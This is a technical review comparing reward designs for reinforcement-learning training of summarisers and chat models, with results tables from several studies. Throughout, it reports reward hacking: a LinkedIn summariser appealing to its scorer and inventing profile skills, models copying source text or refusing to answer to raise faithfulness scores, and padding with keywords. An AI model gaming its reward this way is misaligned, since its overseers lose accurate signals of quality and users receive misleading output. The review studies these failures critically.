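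| Rewards | 3B: ROUGE-1 | 3B: BERTScore | 7B: ROUGE-1 | 7B: BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 50.87 | 76.58 | 51.11 | 77.29 |
| BERTScore | 47.21 | 83.10 | 48.40 | 83.42 |
| BERTScore, ROUGE | 58.00 | 83.22 | 58.80 | 83.50 |
| BERTScore, ROUGE, length | 58.50 | 83.28 | 59.05 | 83.58 |

Training on BERTScore alone raised it by more than six points but lowered ROUGE-1 by about three. Adding ROUGE to the reward raised ROUGE-1 by more than ten points without lowering BERTScore. The length term added at most half a point. The table shows that training can raise both kinds of overlap together, but it doesn't show that the summaries got better, because the model was trained on these same scores.

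The second dataset, SAMSum, has 14,700 short English chats for training, with summaries by linguists. Here the researchers trained Qwen3 with and without the principles, and tested it both with and without a reasoning step before the summary:

| Summaries | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Preference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | – | – | 0.497 | 0.755 |
| No reasoning: overlap and length | 48.85 | 72.64 | 0.444 | 0.666 |
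| No reasoning: principles added | 47.40 | 70.34 | 0.556 | 0.796 |
| Reasoning: overlap and length | 50.78 | 74.67 | 0.488 | 0.685 |
| Reasoning: principles added | 49.78 | 73.32 | 0.668 | 0.835 |

The principles lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.0 to 1.5 points and BERTScore by 1.4 to 2.3 points, but raised faithfulness by 13 to 15 percentage points, and preference by even more in the version with reasoning. These gains are the best evidence in the study, because neither faithfulness nor preference was a training reward. Faithfulness is the share of claims that a small checker, HHEM-2.1-Open, accepts. The checker is weak. In the comparison by Tamber and colleagues, HHEM-2.1 had a balanced accuracy of only 67 per cent when judging claim by claim. Preference is a score from WorldPM-72B, a large reward model. The paper calls it human preference, but no people rated the summaries.

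The ablation adds all four principles at once, so it can't show how much the faithfulness principle contributed. The conciseness principle could have raised the share of supported claims by itself, if it led the model to drop claims that were less likely to be supported. The table also lacks a row for the model before GRPO, so we can't rule out that the overlap rewards reduced faithfulness and the principles only restored it.

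Mei and colleagues also compare their models with six of OpenAI's, but those figures are unusable. Each OpenAI model has exactly the same ROUGE and BERTScore results on Chinese customer service as on English chats, so at least one set of results must be wrong.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) found a similar trade-off on a more distant task, training a model to put another model's internal activations into words. The reward gave weights of 0.35 each to recovering the gist and the details, both tested with questions, and 0.30 to overlap in wording. Compared with using only the two question-based rewards, this raised the overlap score from 0.211 to 0.228, with moderate losses on gist and detail. An overlap weight of 0.7 raised the score to 0.241 but caused a larger loss on gist.

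### Several documents: topics plus ROUGE

A summary of several news reports has to draw on all of them. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a reward for covering each document's topics. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lists five or ten topic phrases for each document and five for the summary, and a second model turns the phrases into vectors. Coverage is the average similarity between each document topic and its closest summary topic, and precision is the average similarity between each summary topic and its closest document topic. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over the documents.

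The model in training had only 0.5 billion parameters. In early trials its summaries grew to as much as five times the target length, so the researchers added the reward

$$R_{\text{length}} = \exp\left(-\frac{|L_{\text{target}} - L|}{L_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

which is 0.37 for a summary of twice the target length and 0.02 for one of five times that length. They divided each reward by its standard deviation, measured on about 5 per cent of the training data, and doubled the weight on topics. This is a fixed rescaling, though the spread across a sample of documents can differ from the spread within each group.

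A further version added ROUGE to the reward, with the same weight as topics. The table shows the geometric mean of three ROUGE scores on news reports (Multi-News) and scientific abstracts (Multi-XScience). All versions trained with GRPO also had the length reward.

| Training | Multi-News | Multi-XScience |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.31 | 11.19 |
| Supervised | 23.18 | 17.72 |
| GRPO on topics | 20.20 | 13.86 |
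| GRPO on ROUGE | 21.61 | 17.43 |
| GRPO on topics and ROUGE | 23.40 | 17.71 |

Training on topic and ROUGE rewards together produced higher ROUGE scores than training on ROUGE without the topic reward. One possible reason is that a summary that misses a document's main topics also misses the reference's words, and the topic reward makes it easier for a small model to learn to cover those topics. The result is fairly reliable, since each figure averages three runs of each of two trained models.

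GPT-4.1 then compared summaries of 100 inputs from each dataset, judging each pair once in each order. It preferred the topics-and-ROUGE model to the supervised one 78 and 71 times on news, and 86 and 83 times on scientific abstracts. It preferred the model trained without ROUGE to the supervised one 64 and 57 times on news, and 90 and 83 times on abstracts. ROUGE seems to have helped on news but not on abstracts. GPT-4.1 didn't compare the topics-and-ROUGE model with the ROUGE-only one, so these results don't show what topics added to ROUGE.

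None of this measures faithfulness. Headline B is about the council, the library and repair costs, so it would score nearly as well on topics as a true headline. Li and colleagues tried an entailment scorer in a preliminary analysis, but it sometimes rated summaries from an untrained model above the human references. Some of those summaries largely repeated the first paragraph of a source, which made their sentences easy to support. Two of the researchers also read 200 summaries to check whether the model was raising its reward by repeating topic words, and found no sign of it.

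### Clinical reports: overlap without a faithfulness check

Medicine is a field where a reversed finding could do real harm. Grazhdanski (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Spanish Clinical Case Report Summarization*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 500 case reports for a shared task at the CLEF conference. The reward was 1.5 times ROUGE-L plus 3 times BERTScore, plus up to 0.5 for the right format, with nothing for faithfulness. These are the results on 92 validation reports:

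| Model | ROUGE-L precision | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F1 | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 0.221 | 0.426 | 0.280 | 0.753 |
| Supervised training | 0.116 | 0.494 | 0.188 | 0.713 |
| GRPO | 0.264 | 0.368 | 0.295 | 0.758 |
| GRPO with a written plan first | 0.129 | 0.472 | 0.202 | 0.730 |

GRPO improved F1 by 0.014. Precision rose and recall fell, as happens when summaries get shorter, so the model may have learned little more than to write shorter summaries. On the official test set, F1 was almost the same at 0.290, but precision (0.364) and recall (0.267) were nearly the reverse of the validation figures. BERTScore's precision and recall were also reversed. One of the two evaluations probably swapped the summary with the reference, which leaves F1 unchanged but makes it uncertain whether the summaries were longer or shorter than the references.

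Grazhdanski doubled the weight on BERTScore because it measures similarity of meaning. But across the seven systems in the validation comparison, ROUGE-L F1 varied by 0.106 and BERTScore F1 by 0.045. After weighting, these ranges were 0.16 and 0.14, so the two rewards probably had similar influence.

The version that wrote a plan before the summary scored below the untrained model. Grazhdanski suggests that its extra format rewards competed with the other two. Alternatively, the scorer may have counted the plan as part of the summary, since the only processing step the paper describes is trimming blank space from the ends of the text. The extra text would explain why precision halved while recall rose.

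The study used no clinician, judge or other measure outside the reward. It shows that GRPO can raise overlap slightly with 500 examples and a single graphics processor, but gives no evidence that the summaries are safer or more useful to a doctor.

### Summaries that another model has to use

A developer can avoid reference summaries by testing whether a summary helps with a later task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this at LinkedIn in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model condenses about 5,000 tokens of a member's profile and job searches into a short paragraph. A larger model reads only the paragraph and a job advertisement, then predicts whether the member applied.

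They tried two rewards for a single job. One was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The other used the larger model's confidence:

$$R = \begin{cases} \ln p(\text{yes}) - \ln p(\text{no}) & \text{if the member applied} \\ \ln p(\text{no}) - \ln p(\text{yes}) & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the member did apply. Raising p(yes) from 0.5 to 0.9, with p(no) making up the rest, adds 2.2 to this reward, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds another 2.4. The second step doesn't change the first kind of reward, because the prediction was already right. The confidence reward therefore encourages whatever makes the larger model more certain.

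In an example based on invented data, the resulting summary focused on the member's recent applications and ignored most of the profile. It ended with an appeal to the scorer: "The relevance score for these job types is extremely high".

The limits on the reward may have made this worse, though the researchers don't discuss it. They clipped rewards to between −4 and 6 to keep training stable. Half the training examples were jobs the member had applied for. Summaries that always made the larger model almost certain of "yes" would get 6 on that half and −4 on the other, for an average of +1, while summaries that left the model undecided would average 0.

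OpenAI's o1 graded the summaries, and human annotators checked its grades and reasons. With the confidence reward, the summaries scored 84.7 per cent for accuracy and 75 per cent for conciseness. With the right-or-wrong reward, they scored 89.5 and 94 per cent. Coverage of the sources hardly differed, at 80.1 and 80.7 per cent, so a developer who measured only coverage would have missed the lower accuracy and conciseness with the confidence reward.

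Arora and colleagues added two more rewards to deal with other tricks. The summaries kept getting longer, so they added a penalty of 0.00001 × (length − 150)² for summaries over 150 tokens. The penalty is only 0.1 at 250 tokens but 7.2 at 1,000, and it held the length at around 150. Zhang and colleagues used a similar penalty in SumOne. Arora and colleagues' model also sometimes appended a list of jobs the member might like, always as a new paragraph, so they subtracted 1 for any output with more than one paragraph. This stops the lists, but it would not catch the appeal to the scorer, which fits in a single paragraph.

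Nothing in the reward checks faithfulness, and the model filled gaps in sparse profiles with guesses. Given a profile with only a current role and education, it described the member as skilled in leadership, public speaking and Microsoft Office. The paper treats such guesses as a useful way to enrich thin profiles, but a faithfulness judge would have to reject them. The evidence that the summaries are useful is stronger than the evidence for their accuracy, which twenty LinkedIn employees rated at an average of 4.05 out of 5 for their own summaries. In a two-week test on the live site, the summaries raised clicks by 1.48 per cent and job applications by 1.2 per cent compared with hand-made features.

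Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, considered a faithfulness reward and decided against it. One of their models at Meta summarises an advertisement and the web page it leads to, and another reads the summaries and decides whether the advertisement is misleading. The paper gives a general formula for the reward:

$$R = \alpha \cdot \text{correct decision} + \beta \cdot \text{faithfulness} + \gamma \cdot \text{fluency}$$

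The researchers set β and γ to zero and reported that the correct decision and the KL penalty were enough to keep the summaries faithful and fluent. The system's F1 score for recognising honest advertisements rose from 74.75 per cent after the first round of training to 79.25 per cent after the third. The improvement in its decisions is credible because experts had corrected the labels in the test set.

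This shows that a summariser can become more useful without a faithfulness reward. The task provides some protection against false summaries, since the second model sees only the summaries and a false one will often lead it to a wrong decision. But the paper claims that no faithfulness was lost and reports no measurement of it. A summary that invented a mismatch between a misleading advertisement and its web page would earn the same reward as one that described the real mismatch. The second model also retrains on the new summaries in each round, so it could learn to rely on such inventions.

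### Precision, detail and relevance

Rewards for factuality, meaning whether a text is true, run into similar problems. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer open questions at length. A system called VeriScore splits each answer into claims and checks them against web searches. If F of T claims have support, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu \cdot [\text{better than the starting model's answer}]$$

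The three terms stand for precision, detail and relevance. For relevance, a judge compares the answer with one from the starting model, and the bracket is 1 if the new answer is better and 0 if not. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| λ (detail) | μ (relevance) | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
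|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When the reward combined precision with a weight of 0.01 on detail and none on relevance, the model achieved the highest precision and gave more detail than with precision alone, but had the lowest win rate. It had learned to add general facts with little bearing on the question. In an early experiment, a model with little knowledge of an immigration lawyer named Leon Wildes wrote a long and accurate account of immigration law. Headline D has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Adding the relevance reward brought the win rate back above 50 per cent and lowered precision by seven points, so part of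 the earlier precision had come from easy, irrelevant claims.

The paper warns that rewarding precision alone leads to short answers, but in this table the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The +1 in the denominator, included to avoid division by zero, probably helped. An answer whose only claim is true gets 1/2, while one with 30 claims, all true, gets 30/31.

Even a weight of 0.01 on detail had a visible effect, although doubling the supported claims from 20 to 40 adds less than 0.007 to the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation can't have magnified the term, because the researchers used a version of GRPO that omits that step. They set the weight on detail to zero for their main model because rewarding precision and relevance already produced 23 per cent more supported claims than before training.

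The evaluation was partly independent of the training reward. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged relevance in training and GPT-4o judged the final answers, but both stages used VeriScore, with different models inside it. Chen and colleagues used no human raters because of the cost. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guards against unhelpful answers differently, by adding a preference-trained reward model and terms for format and length to its factual checks.

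### Short and copied summaries

In the library example, combining ROUGE with faithfulness still rewards two poor strategies. Headline C leaves out the reason for the closure but gets the highest reward of the four headlines, 0.885 with equal weights. A copy of the whole newspaper sentence gets a higher reward than A, the best headline, under all three formulas. The copy has an overlap of 0.25 and is perfectly faithful, so the equally weighted sum gives it 0.625, compared with 0.556 for A. The gated sum gives the same two numbers, and the product gives the copy 0.25 and A 0.111.

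A stricter faithfulness score would not change this, because the safest way to avoid every error would still be to write less or to copy. Zero tolerance for errors does seem to make models more faithful, however. *MARCH* (2026) compared two faithfulness rewards for Llama 3.1 8B. With a reward based on the error rate, the model's score on the summaries in RAGTruth, a dataset for detecting hallucinations, rose from 71.3 to 80.0. With a reward of −1 for any error and 0 otherwise, it rose to 88.7. When the model that checks the claims was also trained, the gap shrank to two points, with 87.3 for the error-rate reward and 89.3 for the zero-tolerance reward.

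The most thorough study of copying concerns long answers based on retrieved passages. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found that sentences a model writes itself are unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as those it copies. Human labels on RAGTruth show an even wider gap, with 12.2 per cent of original sentences unsupported and 1.9 per cent of copied ones. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and s_c and s_a are the rates of support for copied and original sentences, the faithfulness reward is

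$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

By the human figures, a model can raise its score from 0.878 to 0.981 by going from copying nothing to copying everything, without becoming more reliable when it writes its own sentences.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and then tried two common remedies, a KL penalty and a penalty for copying. A sentence is "empty" if the question alone supports it, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column shows how well the answers matched known short answers.

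| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Faithfulness | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

Each remedy stopped the copying from growing but led to another way of avoiding risk. With the copy penalty, the model refused to answer most questions. None of these rewards included overlap with a reference. An overlap term would probably have prevented the 14-word answers and the refusals, since both would have had low recall. It would do less to prevent copying, because references reuse phrases from their sources.

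Pham and colleagues instead give each sentence credit only if it isn't copied, says more than the question does, and has support in the passages. GRPO then compares individual sentences, so a copied sentence no longer gains from appearing in a good answer. In one example, an answer had one copied sentence, one empty sentence and one well-supported original sentence. Ordinary GRPO gave all three an advantage of +0.5, while the new method gave the original sentence +1.0 and the other two −1.0.

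Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate of original sentences fell by 38 per cent, and the number that were supported rose by 46 per cent. Gemma-4-31B, which is from a different model family than the checker used in training, judged the error rate, and human annotators confirmed the drop. Only part of the method would transfer to summaries, because the test for empty sentences needs a question and "summarise this article" is too vague to serve as one. A summary that left out every important point could still get full credit for its sentences.

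### Shared errors and different evaluators

Combining two scores helps most when they make different mistakes. In the SAMSum experiment, the checker accepted only 75 per cent of the claims in the human references. It must have misjudged some of them, but ROUGE, BERTScore and the length term all rewarded the model for resembling those references, including their unsupported claims. The principles were the only part of the reward that could discourage such claims.

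A judge can also reproduce the gaps in a reference summary. He et al. had Gemini 3 Flash evaluate summaries of Reddit posts, giving it both the post and a human summary. To get full marks, a summary has to capture the main entities and the conclusion that the human summary mentions. A library headline that gave the month of closure but not the repair costs would lose marks for that omission under both ROUGE and this judge. The instructions also put a summary with a serious false claim in the same band, 3 to 4 out of 10, as one that misses the main subject, so B and D would tie again.

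The studies differ a good deal in how independent their evaluations were:

| Study | Automatic evaluation beyond the rewards | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | A faithfulness checker and a reward model | None |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Ratings of topics; a check of 200 summaries for repetition |
| Grazhdanski | None | None |
| Arora and colleagues | o1 | Checks of o1's grades; 20 employees; a live test |
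| Ahmed and colleagues | None for the summaries | Expert labels for the advertisements |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | None |
| Pham and colleagues | Gemma-4-31B, two other checkers and two judges of whole answers | Annotators checked the drop in errors |

A second faithfulness checker isn't enough to expose copying. Two checkers that Pham and colleagues kept out of training also accepted copied sentences more often than original ones in almost every comparison, because copied sentences are supported. Two judges that rated whole answers were more informative. Every method the researchers compared with their own had raised the faithfulness reward, but neither judge preferred any of the resulting models to the starting model. They rated the new method's answers about equal to the starting model's, so even that method improved reliability but not overall quality.

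*MO-GRPO* (2025) reports a clearer reversal in translation into Chinese, with BLEURT and TRank as the rewards. TRank varied more, so it had more influence on training. With a Llama model, ordinary GRPO raised TRank but lowered BLEURT, often because the model produced text that wasn't Chinese, and a GPT-based evaluation rated the trained model well below the starting one. With a Qwen model, the same rewards and algorithm improved the translations.

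## Does partial checking reduce reliance on reward models?

A reward model creates four problems for a developer. People have to compare outputs to produce its training labels, and scoring with it takes memory and computation. Its single score has to cover every quality that no other check measures, and a model trained on it can learn to exploit its mistakes. Overlap scores, faithfulness judges and checklists may reduce some of these problems without reducing others.

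### Replacing preference labels with references

BLEU needs reference answers but no preference labels. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how often the answer people preferred also had the higher BLEU score. They used about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users get answers from two chatbots and choose the better one. Language models wrote the reference answers.

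With five references per prompt, BLEU matched the user's choice 74.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.7 per cent for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. For a reward model with 27 billion parameters, the paper gives two figures for the same test, 75.6 per cent in the introduction and 77.6 per cent in the results. With either figure, BLEU came within three and a half points of the reward models.

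ROUGE did much worse in the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, where it was little or no better than chance. The Chatbot Arena pairs may be easier, since always choosing the longer answer was right 65.1 per cent of the time. BLEU's agreement also depended on the quality of the references. It was above 72 per cent with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but 60.9 per cent with one from a model of 0.5 billion parameters, which was worse than choosing by length. The result also applies more to chat than to summaries, since only 390 of the roughly 18,000 Chatbot Arena prompts that the researchers sorted by type asked for a summary.

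Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They started with 50,000 instructions that already had reference answers, 45.2 per cent of them written by people, and trained on the 5,000 for which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. GPT-4.1 mini graded the trained models on four chat benchmarks. These are the averages:

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
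|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 updates | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

Training on BLEU produced nearly 90 per cent of the reward model's improvement on the larger Qwen model and about 60 per cent on the smaller one. On Llama, it did slightly better than the reward model. Two authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which reward had produced them. They rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5 and 52.5 per cent of cases. Because these figures count ties in BLEU's favour, they show at most that the two rewards worked about equally well.

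The average of BLEU and a reward model's score, with both put on the same scale, matched people's judgments more often than either score alone. But training on this combination did not produce a better model. On the 1,000 hardest prompts, the benchmark average was 43.9 for the combination, 45.3 for BLEU and 44.1 for the reward model. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no sign that adding the reward model to BLEU helped training.

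### Checking selected keywords

BLEU gives "to" as much credit as "close", although only "close" conveys what the council decided. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, try to match only the words that matter. In their method, RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards), GPT-4o-mini first lists the key points that a good answer should address, then picks keywords of one or two words from the reference for each point. The keywords make up about 15 per cent of the reference.

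During training, a program finds the keywords in the model's output. If there are M key points, and K_z and K_y are the sequences of keywords for one point in the reference and the output, the content reward is

$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{len}\big(\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\text{len}(K_z^m), \text{len}(K_y^m)\big)}$$

where LCS is the longest common subsequence, as in ROUGE-L. With several references, each key point gets its best score. A style reward comes from three to six short programs that GPT-4o-mini writes for each reference, to test features such as length, paragraph count and the use of lists. The total reward is the average of content and style.

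Suppose the key points for the library example are the decision, with the keywords "council", "close" and "library", and the reason, with the keyword "repair costs". The false headline B gets 2/3 for the decision and 1 for the reason, so its content reward is 0.83. C gets 0.50, A gets 0.17 and D gets 0. If all four headlines do equally well on style, B's advantage is +1.43, up from +1.13 under ROUGE-L. Choosing better words to match doesn't help here, because the one wrong word that reverses B's meaning loses it only one match.

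Still, RLVRR did well on chat benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues trained on 10,000 random prompts with references from GPT-4o-mini and averaged the results on five benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Supervised, same 10,000 prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Supervised, 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
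| GRPO, BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| GRPO, 8B reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| GRPO, RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

RLVRR beat the reward model by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and it also beat supervised training on ten times as many prompts. The choice of keywords accounts for some of this. With randomly chosen keywords, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 27.0 instead of 31.1. Removing the style reward lowered its score to 28.3. (The averages mix four percentages with one mark out of ten, so they are not comparable with those of Chang and colleagues.)

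### Why BLEU beat supervised training in one study and lost in the other

On the 7-billion-parameter model, BLEU beat supervised training by 4.6 points in the main comparison by Chang and colleagues but lost to it by 4.7 points in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues. The amount of supervised training is probably the main reason the results differ. Chang and colleagues gave both methods one pass through the 5,000 prompts. GRPO produces eight answers for each prompt, so its pass took 1,250 updates, compared with about 157 for supervised training. When they extended supervised training to 1,250 updates, it scored 45.8, slightly above BLEU's 44.6.

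Jiang and colleagues ran three passes of supervised training but only one of GRPO. Compared with the other study, their learning rate was four times as high for supervised training and half as high for GRPO.

The prompts differed too. BLEU works best on prompts where the starting model does badly. Chang and colleagues ran a test with 1,000 prompts, in which the BLEU-trained model averaged 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on random ones and 33.4 on the easiest. Jiang and colleagues used random prompts for every method.

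Long references may have worsened BLEU's results. Chang and colleagues excluded references of more than 512 tokens, while Jiang and colleagues generated extra references that averaged about 650. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote references 4.5 times as long as the answers, BLEU's agreement with people fell to 69.5 per cent. Training on Gemini's references gave an average score of 34.6, about the same as no training.

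No experiment separates these causes. But the comparison with equal numbers of updates suggests that a developer with good references may gain as much from imitating them as from using BLEU as a reward. On the 3-billion-parameter model, imitation scored almost four points higher. The evidence for RLVRR is stronger, because it beat supervised training even when the supervised training used far more data.

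### Preferences behind the references

Neither BLEU nor RLVRR uses preference labels directly, but their references often come from models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude, which are trained partly on human preferences. A smaller model rewarded for resembling those references inherits some of the same preferences. Both methods therefore still rely on some preference labelling, done by the company that trained the reference model.

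The reference model doesn't have to be especially strong. With references from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, BLEU training reached 41.9, compared with 42.4 with Claude's references. But Llama's developers also trained it on preferences. The best result in that comparison, 45.3, came from the original mixture of human-written and generated references. A newspaper with an archive of its editors' summaries could avoid preference labels altogether if the summaries are good, but the news highlights that Stiennon and colleagues examined often weren't good.

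Using references also saves fewer preference labels than it first appears to. Both teams compared their methods with public reward models from the Skywork family, which they could download without collecting any preferences themselves. References save labels mainly when no existing reward model suits the task, for example when summarising court decisions in a language with few speakers. Evaluation usually depends on preferences too. GPT-4.1 mini, another model trained partly on preferences, graded most of the benchmarks in both studies.

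### Computing cost

BLEU takes far less time to compute than a reward model's score. Chang and colleagues measured 0.005 seconds per answer for the version they used in training, 0.0008 seconds for a faster version and 0.039 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter reward model. But scoring takes up only a small part of a training step. When Jiang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model, a step took 121.6 seconds with random rewards, 122.4 seconds with RLVRR (0.71 per cent more) and 131.6 seconds with the reward model (8.28 per cent more). The same reward model would probably add a smaller percentage if the model being trained were larger.

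RLVRR also requires references and checks to be prepared, but this cost only $21.36 for the 10,000 prompts. Chang and colleagues spent about $352 on generated references for 50,000 prompts.

A developer who replaces an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a checklist and a large judge will probably need more computation. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) scored outputs with a checklist, some program checks and an overall grade. A judge with 35 billion parameters marked each checklist item separately, often after reasoning about it. The judge ran on 16 graphics processors, as many as the training used. Soft-RLVR likewise needs dozens of judge calls for each group of responses, while a reward model scores each response in one pass.

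### Qualities that the checks leave out

The library headlines can pass checks on faithfulness, coverage and length but still be awkward or useless to a particular reader. If no check covers these qualities, the developer can leave them out of the reward or have a learned scorer judge them.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the reward doesn't use reference answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same PPO settings and 5,000 prompts in each run, and varied only the prompts and the reward. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions from many subjects or open-ended chat requests. One type of reward compared the final answer with a reference answer, using a rule for the mathematics problems and a small model for the web questions. The other came from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scored the whole response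 without seeing a reference answer.

The table shows results on MATH500 and two chat benchmarks. The chat scores are the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model's response to that of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
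| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics and chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

All of the runs, including the one trained only on chat, produced similar gains in mathematics, but their chat scores varied much more. Checking answers to mathematics problems improved chat, but the gain was only 45 per cent of the best run's on AlpacaEval 2 and 71 per cent on Arena-Hard. More data of the same kind doesn't seem to help, since an existing model trained with answer checks on 46 times as many prompts scored 30.3 and 65.0 on the same benchmarks.

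Yin and colleagues conclude that large gains in open-ended conversation require a reward model, but their table suggests that the prompts matter at least as much. The best run scored 31.3 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than the run that used answer checks on mathematics problems. Replacing the answer check with the reward model on the same problems added only 4.4 of those points, and then switching to chat prompts added the other 26.9. The answer check could not have used the chat prompts, which have no reference answers, so much of the reward model's value came from making those prompts usable.

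The pattern also held for a model with 8 billion parameters. The best run's lead over the two answer-check runs on AlpacaEval 2 depends a lot on the judge. It shrank from 26–31 points to 10–13 with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge.

The study used an answer check, which is about the narrowest partial check possible, and did not test overlap, faithfulness or checklists. Jiang and colleagues fill part of this gap. Their 3-billion-parameter model's score on open-ended benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 22.6 after training on mathematics with an answer check. It scored 31.1 after training on open-ended prompts with keyword and style checks, compared with 28.8 with a reward model. Partial checks can therefore make open-ended prompts usable too, as long as somebody supplies the references.

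### Keeping an overall grade beside the checks

Weng and colleagues assume that separate checks will always miss something, and keep an overall grade for the rest. GPT-5 writes a weighted checklist for each prompt before training, and another model turns explicit requirements, such as word limits, into small programs. During training, the judge marks the checklist items and also grades the response as a whole from 0 to 10. If s_r is the checklist score, s_c the share of program checks passed and s_g the overall grade divided by 10, the reward is

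$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

α starts at 1, which gives the overall grade a third of the weight. If the prompt has no requirements that a program can check, s_c drops out and the overall grade starts with half the weight. α falls to 0 over 800 training steps. The researchers reason that responses to the same prompt become more alike in general quality during training, so there is less difference for the overall grade to measure.

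They first tested the scores without training, on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that measures how well a scorer picks the better response. The overall grade alone scored 80.0 and the checklist alone 77.0. Together they scored 84.7, and adding the program checks raised this to 85.1. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1. The overall grade contains information that the checklist lacks.

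That information mattered much less in training. The next table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on IFEval, which tests explicit requirements, and on WritingBench, in which GPT-4.1 grades pieces of writing:

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall grade | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Checklist | 64.7 | 57.9 |
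| Checklist and overall grade | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Checklist, overall grade and program checks | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Adding the overall grade to the checklist raised the average over these two benchmarks and a third, IFBench, from 47.2 to 47.8. Adding the program checks then raised it to 49.9. The overall grade may have contributed so little partly because its weight fell throughout training, but the researchers did not test a constant weight.

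The reward model was almost as good as the full combination on writing, but it left the trained model slightly worse than before at meeting explicit requirements. This suggests using programs to check word limits and a learned scorer to judge the prose. However, the checklist came within a point of the reward model on writing without any new preference labels.

The overall grade comes from a general language model that the researchers did not train as a reward model. This model is still a learned scorer, and it judges quality without being given a definition of it, so the method narrows the role of learned scoring but does not remove it.

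### Exposure to reward hacking

A model can exploit a computed check as well as a learned one. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced RLVRR's subsequence formula with the share of keywords found anywhere in the response. The model learned to write very long responses to include more keywords, and its average score fell from 31.1 to 17.8. This was no better than removing the content reward, which gave 18.1.

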